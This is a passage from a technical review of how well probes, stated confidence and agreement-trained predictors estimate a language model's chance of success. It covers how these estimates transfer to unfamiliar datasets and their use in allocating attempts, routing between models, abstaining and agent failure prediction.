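The probes transferred inconsistently across subjects. The GSM8K probe for gpt-oss-20b had an error of 0.863 on SimpleQA, where always reporting its training average of 0.96 would give at least 0.84, so it had learned almost nothing that applied to the new questions. Yet the TriviaQA probe for the same model had an error of 0.027 on GSM8K, slightly better than the GSM8K probe's own 0.029. The TriviaQA probe for Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.241 on GSM8K. The two TriviaQA probes had similar errors on TriviaQA itself, so a developer could not have predicted from those errors which would transfer.

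Changing the temperature did much less harm. Over three models and three datasets, cutting the temperature to a quarter of its recommended value raised the probe's error by at most 0.022. The error of stated confidence rose more in one case, from 0.120 to 0.186 for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, but it stayed below 0.10 with isotonic regression. Yang and colleagues did not try a new version of the model, which would be a harder test.

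### Where trivia probes stop working

Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA and tested them on three other factual datasets and two math datasets. The table shows the range of AUROC across six models, alongside results for the baseline that used another model's embeddings of the questions.

| Test questions | Probe | Question embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
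| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probes transferred to simple sums as well as they did to any of the factual datasets, but they failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. The failure therefore wasn't due to numbers as such, and more training data from TriviaQA did not help. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that success at recalling facts shows up differently in the activations than success at reasoning through arithmetic.

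The GSM8K result warrants caution because the six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, whereas one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 89% in the Self-Calibration experiments. The prompts probably led the models to answer without writing out their working. If so, the labels describe how often the models succeed without it, and a probe might do better or worse at predicting success with a full reasoning trace.

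*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more widely, fitting a logistic-regression probe on each of seven datasets and testing it on the other six. The datasets covered general facts, reading passages, biology and arithmetic word problems. The probes used activations from the end of the finished answer, so they estimated whether that answer was right rather than μ. Probes trained on TriviaQA, SimpleQA or Natural Questions ranked answers fairly well on the other two, while those trained on biology or mathematics worked mostly within their own subject.

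Azizian and colleagues found successful transfer between SimpleQA and TriviaQA, while Yang and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.569 for the same pair. These results are probably compatible, because the first study scored how questions were ranked and the second scored the predicted probabilities. A probe that ranks TriviaQA questions sensibly but gives nearly all of them a confidence close to zero would produce both results. The explanation is not certain because the two studies used different models and inputs.

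### Five degrees of unfamiliarity

Studies disagree about whether probes transfer partly because their test data differed from their training data by different amounts. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed earlier work and found that no two papers tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and that more than half tested only one type of shift. The team then trained over 2,000 probes, mostly with 1,800 training examples each, and varied how much the training data differed from the test data.

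Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures ranking. It discards the least confident responses first and records the average quality of the rest at every stage. If A is the area under that curve, the ratio is

(A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

The score is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random. The table shows the probe that held up best overall, a small neural network applied to middle-layer activations averaged over the response. The last row instead uses the probability the model assigned to its own response, which requires no training.

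| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama, long responses | Gemma, long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
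| None (response probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the Llama probe beat the response probability only when it was trained on data from the test dataset, and the Gemma probe did not beat it even then. On unfamiliar data, only one of the eleven trained methods beat the response probability, and it did so for only one model, in the mildest setting (0.59 against 0.57).

These probes all use the response. Stacey and colleagues also tested one that used only the last token before the response, which makes it closer to a predictor of μ. On a smaller group of datasets, its score fell from 0.46 in familiar domains to 0.25 when it was trained on several other datasets and 0.07 when the task was different. The pre-answer probe has less information to use, and in this test it also transferred less well than the probe that averaged over the response, which still scored 0.25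 when the task was different.

The long responses were summaries and answers to biomedical questions, and for these the choice of grader matters as much as the choice of training data. Stacey and colleagues mostly graded with AlignScore, a program that estimates whether a response is factually consistent with a reference. When they graded with a language model instead, the figure for Llama's long responses in the second row of the table improved from 0.03 to 0.14. For short answers after training on a different task, the probe kept 71% of its familiar-data score with the language model as grader and 56% with AlignScore.

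They then trained a probe on the judge's labels and tested it against AlignScore. It scored −0.08 on long biomedical answers, even though the training and test questions came from the same dataset. A probe trained on AlignScore labels scored 0.39. The judge and AlignScore evidently grade long responses by different standards, so a probe can appear to fail to transfer to a new subject when only the standard of correctness has changed. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer mostly avoid this difficulty.

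### Code in another language or benchmark

Tests can grade programs automatically in any domain, which leaves less doubt about the graders. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on unseen problems in the other two.

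One probe used activations from the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, it ranked programs with an AUROC of 0.891 in the training language and 0.755 in another. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.720 and 0.669. An untrained alternative, the model's probability of "Yes" when asked whether its finished program was correct, stayed near 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b in both languages. For Qwen3-Coder, the trained probe therefore had a large advantage over this alternative in the training language but about none in the other.

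Campos and colleagues also tested predictors across LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries. The predictors had to identify problems the model solves in at least half of its attempts, roughly those with μ above 0.5. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached an AUROC of 0.884 on LiveCodeBench, against 0.906 for one trained on LiveCodeBench. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench reached 0.638 on BigCodeBench, against 0.671 for one trained there. For gpt-oss-20b, the same two transfers lowered AUROC by 0.03 and 0.10. Each prediction averages scores over several finished programs, so it is not a pre-answer estimate, but the results show that signs of a hard problem can carry over between quite different benchmarks.

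Signs that the model has misjudged a program did not hold up in unfamiliar domains. A probe that predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's yes-or-no verdict on its own program was right scored 0.699 on LiveCodeBench but 0.480 on BigCodeBench, which is no better than chance. Every predictor in the study was also weak at choosing between programs for the same problem once the language changed. This weakness matters little for estimating μ, because μ is the same for all attempts at a problem.

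The study measured only ranking. Programs written by gpt-oss-20b passed 80% of the time on LiveCodeBench's puzzles and 46% of the time on BigCodeBench's practical tasks, so a predictor calibrated on the puzzles could easily be 30 points too confident on the practical tasks with no change in its AUROC.

### Predictors trained on agreement

Zollo and colleagues trained BASC, which learns from matches between pairs of answers, on one dataset and applied it to another. They tested transfer between groups of languages within PolyMath (such as Romance and non-Romance), between PolyMath and GSM8K, and among the three factual datasets. The table compares BASC with the model's own token probabilities and with agreement measured directly from 100 samples.

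| Change | BASC, ECE | BASC, Brier | Token probabilities, ECE | Token probabilities, Brier | 100 samples, ECE | 100 samples, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| Factual dataset | 0.157 | 0.244 | 0.290 | 0.315 | 0.141 | 0.184 |
| Average | 0.110 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.204 | 0.074 | 0.109 |

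BASC transferred best between languages, where the task stays the same. Its advantage over the raw token probabilities almost disappeared when it moved between mathematics datasets. Its average ECE in mathematics was 0.046 when it was trained on the dataset it was tested on, and twice that when it was trained on a different one.

On the factual datasets, BASC had just over half the ECE of the token probabilities, but its Brier score of 0.244 is poor. For the five Qwen3 models in the study, reporting each model's average accuracy for every question would give a better score of about 0.225. BASC lowered the models' inflated confidence but didn't learn to tell their right answers from their wrong ones very well. The theoretical guarantee on its calibration doesn't cover a change of dataset.

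A variant that skipped the probe and only recalibrated token probabilities did worse. It had the lowest ECE of the BASC variants on familiar data, but when the mathematics dataset changed, its ECE was 0.140, higher than the 0.101 of the raw token probabilities. The relation between token probability and agreement evidently differs between GSM8K and PolyMath, so a correction learned on one made calibration worse on the other.

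Ni and colleagues trained EliCal on free-form factual questions, first on agreement and then on a few graded answers. They tested it on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where both the subject matter and the format were new. Its confidence matched correctness significantly better than that of a predictor trained on graded answers alone. Ni and colleagues attribute this to EliCal's lighter reliance on correctness labels, which could tie a predictor to one domain. A simpler possibility is that the agreement stage trains the predictor on hundreds of thousands of questions, while only a thousand have grades. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the kind of label from the effect of the breadth of the questions.

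### Models that state their own confidence

CALIBER trained only on mathematics problems, where the post-answer confidence of its 7B model had an ECE of 0.028. The ECE was higher on unfamiliar datasets, at 0.093 on GPQA, 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA.

On SimpleQA, the 7B model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but not far enough. The 30B version gets only about 5% of these questions right. If the 7B model does no better, its ECE of 0.296 means that its average confidence was at most about 0.35, well below its average of 0.77 on mathematics.

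On all three datasets, CALIBER had a lower ECE than the version with swapped targets, even at 7B, where the swapped version did slightly better on familiar mathematics. This somewhat supports scoring each confidence against its own target.

Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence on TriviaQA. The model's AUROC was 0.774 on that dataset and 0.616 on MMLU. It still ranked answers better than chance (0.5) in the new format, but its advantage over chance fell by more than half.

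ECE figures from different studies are not directly comparable. CALIBER's 0.082 on TriviaQA is much lower than BASC's 0.157 on factual questions, but CALIBER trained one model with an answer key, while BASC had no answer key and its figure is an average over six models and three datasets. ECE also depends on how far accuracy falls. The fair comparisons keep the model and test questions fixed and vary one thing. The tables from Yang and colleagues and from Stacey and colleagues vary the training dataset, the study by Cencerrado and colleagues varies the input, and CALIBER's 7B test varies the training targets.

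### Why transfer fails

Azizian and colleagues blame task-specific directions. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the similarity of two directions is their cosine:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. For most pairs of tasks it was below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose probes transferred well. Across all pairs, it correlated at 0.59 with how well one task's probe did on the other. After refitting with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, probes for different tasks mostly relied on different activations.

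This supports the explanation, but "orthogonal" is too strong a word for it. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size used here, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 is a substantial resemblance. A correlation of 0.59 also accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer. And the cosine between weights is not the same as the similarity between scores. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, the correlation between the scores of two probes is

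w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Activations tend to be strongly correlated with one another, so two probes can have quite different weights and still rank questions similarly. For the same reason, a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may select almost arbitrarily among near-duplicate activations.

In another of their results, a single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, which suggests that one direction can serve all of these tasks if the training data includes them. When one task was left out, a probe trained on the other six did much worse on it, and so did the best weighted combination of those six tasks' specialised probes.

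Changed base rates account for nearly all of the worst Brier errors in the results from Yang and colleagues, though they can't explain an AUROC near 0.5 on GSM8K. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap between average accuracy on GSM8K and on SimpleQA alone gives a squared error of 0.84. The measured errors for transfer between the two datasets were 0.86 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. On TriviaQA, always reporting the GSM8K average would give a Brier score of about 0.25, and the GSM8K probe scored 0.257.

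A predictor may also have learned shallow cues, such as topics or phrasings that happen to go with success in one dataset. The clearest example is the embedding baseline of Cencerrado and colleagues, which was slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA but fell to 0.34 on simple sums for one model, ranking failures above successes. The cues that indicated an easy trivia question were misleading in arithmetic. Probes trained on the narrow datasets, such as Olympic medals, pointed in mostly unrelated directions, which Cencerrado and colleagues take as a sign that the probes also learned dataset-specific cues.

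The three explanations overlap, since a direction can be task-specific because it encodes a shallow cue, but they suggest different fixes. A new average is enough to correct a wrong base rate but not a wrong direction, which needs new training data.

### What helps

The obvious remedy for a wrong direction is to train on a mixture of datasets. Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together, and these mixed probes did about as well on both as the specialised ones. They also avoided the large errors on SimpleQA that came from training on GSM8K alone. For Olmo, the error was 0.040 with the mixture and 0.604 with GSM8K alone. Results varied on other datasets outside the mixture. For all three models, the mixed probe did better than both single-dataset probes on AIME but worse than the GSM8K probe on MATH. On MMLU, it was the best of the three probes for gpt-oss-20b and the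 worst for the other two models.

Mixing therefore works mainly by making fewer tasks unfamiliar. Results from Stacey and colleagues fit this, because they kept the amount of training data fixed. Llama scored 0.46 on short answers when trained on several datasets that included the test task, compared with 0.26 when trained on a single dataset from that task. More complicated probes don't seem to be a substitute for mixing. Azizian and colleagues tried a network that routes each input to some of 16 small expert probes, and on a new task it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same data.

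Some design choices matter mainly in unfamiliar domains. In the experiments by Stacey and colleagues, probes on the middle layer and the last layer scored similarly on familiar data (0.58 and 0.52). When the probes were trained on a different task, the middle layer scored 0.25 and the last layer scored −0.05. A developer who tested only on familiar questions would see little reason to prefer the middle layer.

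A method can also rely less on the probe when a question looks unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each case lay from the training activations and gave more weight to the response probability as the distance grew. On short answers, this matched or beat the probe in every setting. Under the larger shifts, though, its scores were exactly those of the response probability, so it had stopped using the probe. On long responses, where the response probability is useless, the method mostly did no better than chance on unfamiliar data. A predictor that must report μ before the model answers can't use the response probability at all, because there is no response yet.

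Another fallback is a cautious threshold, though it can't help a probe that no longer scores right answers above wrong ones. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the score an answer needs to be accepted, aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. Ordinary thresholds accepted 34% on average and often far more. A version designed for multiple tasks accepted only 9%, but it also rejected three quarters of the right answers.

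Collecting agreement labels in a new domain requires no answer key. In results from Zollo and colleagues, BASC's average ECE on the factual datasets was 0.157 when it trained on another dataset, 0.119 when it trained on unlabelled questions from the target dataset, and 0.064 when it trained on graded answers to the same number of questions. In mathematics, the three figures were 0.095, 0.046 and 0.038. New agreement labels thus closed most of the gap between training on another dataset and training on graded answers in mathematics, but less than half of it on factual questions, where a model more often repeats a wrong answer.

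A few grades from the new domain can fix the base rate. In the example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, it is enough to shift every confidence s by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

log(s′ / (1 − s′)) = log(s / (1 − s)) + b

With b = −1.97, the values become 0.56 and 0.25, almost exactly the true rates of 0.55 and 0.25. Only one number has to be estimated, and with 100 graded attempts at different questions, an accuracy of 0.4 can be measured with a standard error of 0.05. The shift doesn't change the ranking. A trivia probe has an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6 on GSM8K word problems, so its corrected predictions would be little more informative than the average accuracy. Estimating μ usefully for each problem would require retraining on graded word problems.

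## How close does one pass come to sampling, and where is it useful?

Even on familiar questions, one pass provides less information than a set of samples. Zollo and colleagues compared the two over their 36 model-dataset pairs. In the table, both trained predictors use a single response, while the last row uses the agreement rate among 100 responses.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
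|---|---|---|---|
| BASC, five responses per training question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same method with graded answers as labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

BASC matched the ECE of 100 samples but did much worse on the Brier score and AUROC. Always reporting each model's average accuracy gives a Brier score of 0.170. Sampling improves on this by 0.045 and BASC by 0.011, so one pass captures about a quarter of the improvement from sampling. Graded labels raise this to about half. The predictors learned from only 400 questions, and more data might narrow the gap, but the other 99 responses can't be fully predicted from one.

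The difference does not show up in ECE, which only compares averages within groups of questions. On the factual datasets, BASC had a lower ECE than sampling (0.123 against 0.144), probably because its reports distinguish fewer kinds of question. Questions where agreement is too high are then grouped with questions where it is too low, and the errors partly cancel. A single pass is therefore better for estimating how many answers in a large batch are right than for identifying which ones are right.

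Yang and colleagues report the squared error of estimating μ from one graded attempt, scored 0 or 1. On MATH-500, it was 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.054 for Qwen3-8B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. The probes' errors were 0.037, 0.047 and 0.022, respectively. The two methods' errors were also close on AIME, so a probe estimates μ about as accurately as one graded attempt. Averaging ten graded attempts would reduce the single-attempt error to a tenth, but would require ten full responses and an answer key.

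### When the labels pay for themselves

The break-even point is the number of responses generated for training divided by the number saved on each question afterwards. BASC with five responses per training question uses 200 × 5 responses to learn the score and 200 × 2 to recalibrate it, or 1,400 in total. Someone who would otherwise sample ten responses to every question still needs one to answer it, so they save nine per question and break even after 156 questions. If they would otherwise sample only three, they save two per question and break even after 700.

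The break-even point depends a good deal on the cost of the labels. The earlier MATH example used 100 attempts per label and broke even after 120,000 questions. With ten attempts per label, which worked about as well for Yang and colleagues on two other datasets, it would break even after 12,000. Answer keys can cost more than the sampling. If an expert's answer to each of BASC's 400 training questions cost as much as 50 responses, the supervised version would break even after about 2,400 questions instead of 156.

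These calculations treat the two estimates as equally good, which they aren't if the alternative is 100 samples. The calculations also have to start over whenever a new version of the model makes the labels out of date.

### Predicting the result of several attempts

Sometimes one success in several attempts is enough, as when a test suite can pick out the program that works. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − μ)^k, so for one question

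pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k

With μ = 0.3, at least one of four attempts succeeds 76% of the time. This forecast requires a pre-answer confidence because it concerns attempts the model hasn't made yet.

Yang and colleagues put their probes' estimates of μ into this formula and measured the mean squared error against each question's real pass@k.

| Model and test set | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
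|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.058 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.299 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.074 | 0.058 |

The errors on MATH-500 shrink as k grows, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The models solve nearly all of these problems given enough attempts, so always forecasting success would give a low error at k = 64. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe and the stated confidence had identical errors at k = 64 on both test sets, although their errors differed on AIME at k = 1 (0.097 and 0.058). Both were presumably forecasting near-certain success on almost every problem at k = 64.

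On hard problems, the formula magnifies small errors in μ. If the model can never solve a problem but the probe predicts a μ of 0.05, the forecast chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 0.96. Qwen3-8B solves only 21% of AIME problems per attempt, and mistakes like this would explain why its error grows fivefold.

A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated and still give a bad forecast for a whole dataset. Suppose μ is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half, and a predictor reports 0.5 for all of them. Its ECE is zero. It forecasts that the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts will be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, but the true share is 0.5 because more attempts don't help on either half.

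The forecast is too high whenever a calibrated predictor gives the same prediction to questions with different μ, because the curve 1 − (1 − μ)^k bends downwards. For k = 2, the excess is exactly σ², the variance of μ among those questions. In the example, σ² is 0.25, so the forecast is 0.75 instead of 0.5. This may be part of the reason why Yang and colleagues' probes mostly failed to reproduce the real pass@k curves for whole datasets.

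One remedy is to train a separate output for each k, using a label that records whether at least one of k attempts succeeded. The conditional mean of that label is the average pass@k, so the predictor no longer has to estimate pass@k by applying a nonlinear formula to an average success rate.

### Dividing a budget of attempts

Someone with many questions and a fixed number of attempts can spend more of them where they are likely to help. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, start from the gain from one more attempt at a question that has already had b attempts:

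pass@(b + 1) − pass@b = μ(1 − μ)^b

Their algorithm repeatedly assigns the next attempt to the question with the largest predicted gain. With three questions whose μ values are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, and a budget of six attempts, it assigns two attempts to the first, four to the second and none to the third. The expected number of questions solved is 1.75, compared with 1.60 for two attempts at each. Post-answer confidence couldn't be used to plan these attempts in advance, because getting it uses up an attempt.

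On mathematics problems, a predictor on the 7-billion-parameter model Mathstral needed 25% to 50% fewer attempts to reach the same success rate as giving every problem an equal number, at budgets of eight or more attempts per question. The gain was small at lower budgets. On programming problems, the method helped at low budgets but did worse than equal allocation at high ones.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues trace the failure to problems with no chance of success, which made up half of the programming set and 5% of the mathematics set. If the predictor gives such a problem a μ of 0.01, the predicted gain starts low but hardly falls with each attempt. After six attempts at a problem with μ = 0.5, the predicted gain from a seventh is 0.008, so the algorithm makes 25 attempts at the impossible problem before it makes that seventh attempt. A variant that groups problems by predicted success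 and gives each group a single budget avoided this and always beat equal allocation.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of prediction. Both experiments counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which in practice requires a checker. A developer with a checker can make attempts one at a time and stop at the first success, which takes an average of 1.1 attempts instead of eight on a question with μ = 0.9. Prediction would then mainly help the developer decide when to give up. It has a clearer advantage when the attempts must run in parallel.

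In 2026, Yang and colleagues applied the same algorithm to MATH-500 and AIME. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the probe beat equal allocation at every budget, and stated confidence did about as well. Across all three models and both test sets, the two methods beat equal allocation often but not always. Estimates with a lower Brier error against μ tended to give better allocations. Stated confidence can take hundreds of tokens to produce, which could have gone towards an attempt.

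### Stopping when an answer looks right

Without a checker, a system can use confidence to decide when to stop sampling. Huang and colleagues tested such a rule with Self-Calibration, which trains a model to judge its own finished answers. The system samples responses one at a time and returns the first whose confidence reaches a threshold. The rule needs a confidence score for each finished answer, because an estimate of μ is the same for every attempt at a question and would lead the system to either accept the first response or reject them all.

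For Llama-3.1-8B on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, early stopping reached 83.6% accuracy with an average of 16 responses per question. Majority voting and picking the best of 16 responses both reached 81.0%. Weighting each vote by its confidence also gave 83.6%, and reached 85.0% with 94% fewer samples than unweighted voting. That reduction sounds larger than it is, because voting improves very slowly after the first few samples, so even a small gain in accuracy corresponds to many samples.

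The training contributed little to these accuracies. Early stopping on MathQA reached 83.4% with the same responses but the original model's confidence. The trained confidence improved early stopping by less than one point in all but one of the nine pairs of model and dataset. Early stopping and the weighted vote also had identical accuracy in eight of the nine, which is surprising for a rule that returns a single response. Perhaps few responses reached the threshold at this budget and a vote decided most questions.

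### Routing between models

A router sends each question to one of several models. If it chooses before any of them answers, to save the time and money of running the cheap model first, it needs a pre-answer confidence. A cascade, such as the COREA system, runs the cheap model first, so it can use the better-informed post-answer confidence.

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router from five configurations: two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. A separate probe for each configuration i predicts the probability p_i that its majority answer over five attempts will be right. The router picks the configuration with the highest value of

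p_i − λc_i

where c_i is its average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The table gives results on the 5,000 MATH test questions, with costs in dollars at a commercial provider's prices.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | 40.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | 11.78 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | 12.56 |
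| Probe router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 10.35 |
| Router using agreement among five samples | 92.4% | 77.88 |
| Router with perfect knowledge | 95.7% | 6.37 |

The probe router matched the accuracy of the high-effort setting at 69% lower cost, and the paper's headline figure of up to 70% comes from this result. But using medium effort for every question, without a router, costs 71% less than high effort and loses 0.6 points of accuracy. The router at λ = 0.2 cost 12% less than medium effort and had about the same accuracy.

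Results on the other datasets are similar. On GSM8K, always using the small mathematics model gave 94.5% for $0.43, and matching that with the router cost $0.47. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best model's 93.3% for about a third less, but that test has only 30 problems.

Sampling is a poor basis for this kind of routing. The agreement-based router in the table must generate five responses from every configuration before choosing one, so it cost nearly twice as much as the most expensive configuration. The probes only require each model to read the question.

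A cascade can have the same problem. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, give a simple break-even rule. Suppose that a system draws k samples from the small model for every question and passes on a share r of them, and that a response from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model. The total cost per question is k + rγ, and always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper only if

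γ > k / (1 − r)

The experiment used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 GSM8K problems. Based on the models' sizes, an answer from the large model was assumed to take γ = 12 times as much compute as one from the small model, which counts as one unit. With ten samples per question and a share r = 0.56 of questions passed to the large model, the cascade used 16.7 units per question. This was 39% more than always using the large model, but the cascade was also more accurate (52.8% against 48.4%). Five samples identified the small model's failures about as well as ten and could bring the total below 12 units. A pre-answer probe that passed on the same share of questions would use about 0.44 + 0.56 × 12 = 7.2 units, because the small model would only answer the questions it keeps. This estimate doesn't show whether the probe could choose which questions to pass on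 as well as sampling does.

### Controls for a routing signal

Pishehvar and colleagues also show that a routing signal can look better than it is. On generated arithmetic problems, semantic entropy over ten samples predicted the small model's failures with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling added little to what the question already showed. On GSM8K, however, semantic entropy scored 0.871, well above the 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution.

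Predicting whether the small model will fail is also not enough for routing, because the large model may fail too. The GSM8K signal's AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.734 when it was scored on whether switching to the large model would turn a wrong answer into a right one. On some benchmarks, routing can add little accuracy over always using the large model. On the arithmetic problems, even a perfect router would have been only two points more accurate.

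*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), separates these targets further. They ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways: a direct answer, self-correction, a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and deliberation among several agents. On the held-out problems, average token use rose from 18,200 for a direct answer to 622,100 for deliberation, while the share of problems solved rose from 56.3% to 88.9%.

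After a direct answer, the model's estimate of its own failure risk identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.885, but it was much less useful for choosing a remedy. On 8.8% of problems, the planning team was the cheapest method that worked, and on 4.2%, deliberation was the only one that worked. The risk score identified the first group with an average precision of 0.167, compared with 0.088 for a random score, and the second with 0.104, compared with 0.042. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged cases that are correct, averaged over thresholds. A system can't tell from a low chance of success with one method which other method would succeed. It needs an estimate of μ for each method, just as the probe router has one for each model.

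A confidence estimate made before answering can guide the simpler decision of whether to use self-correction. Yang, Jiang and colleagues kept the direct answer when that confidence was at least 70% and used self-correction otherwise. This solved 78.0% of the held-out problems with 45,000 tokens per problem, compared with 73.8% and 71,300 tokens when gpt-oss-120b chose among the methods itself. But always using self-correction solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the confidence threshold saved only about 5% of the tokens.

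### Abstaining

A system can also decline to answer, and here the calibration of the confidence matters as well as the ranking. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining is worth 0, then answering with confidence s has an expected value of s − c(1 − s). The system should answer when

s > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is a predicted accuracy of 0.8. An overconfident predictor would answer too often even if it ranked questions perfectly by accuracy.

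A system can use pre-answer confidence to send a question to a person before the model starts answering. Once an answer exists, post-answer confidence is better. In the earlier question with two kinds of trace, μ is 0.65, so a system that used μ with a threshold of 0.8 would never answer. With a predictor that recognises the better kind of trace, it would answer on 60% of attempts and be right on 95% of those.

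Zollo and colleagues tested abstention with BASC by dropping from 5% to 90% of answers, least confident first. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose considerably faster than it did with token probabilities or stated confidence. With stated confidence, accuracy stopped improving after about half of the answers were dropped. BASC's average confidence also stayed close to the actual accuracy of both the kept and the dropped answers, so an operator could estimate how many errors remained.

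### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so stopping an attempt that is going to fail can save most of its compute if done early. Before the agent starts, the best estimate of its chance of success is the task's μ. As the agent works, the estimate can also use the steps taken so far, and it gradually becomes a confidence in this particular attempt.

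*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate at every step how likely it was to complete the task. It used reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward that compared each estimate with the final outcome of the attempt. On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to 0.68 for simulated household tasks, 0.72 for text adventure games and 0.85 for a simulated online shop.

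A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Counting steps can score well without foresight because each step is labeled with the outcome of its whole attempt, and failed attempts tend to last longer. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 50, with equal numbers of each. A rule that lowers its confidence at every step has an AUROC of 0.90, since 80% of the steps in failed attempts come after step 10. Yet it gives every attempt the same confidence at step 1, when a warning would be most useful. In the household tasks, 20% of attempts succeeded but only 6% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, so failed attempts were about four times as long.

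Hathidara therefore also scored only the first three steps, where the step number alone does no better than chance. For agents trained by acting in the household tasks, AUROC over these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agents learned something beyond how long they had been working.

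The agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail. Among attempts at the same task, early confidence was no better at telling successes from failures than before training, so the agents had learned to estimate something close to μ. In the text adventure games, there was a clear improvement within tasks during the first three steps, but it disappeared over the full attempt.

ECE in the household tasks fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of that came from learning that success is rare, as average confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The practical benefit so far is modest. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But limiting the agent to the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of about 36% both before and after training.
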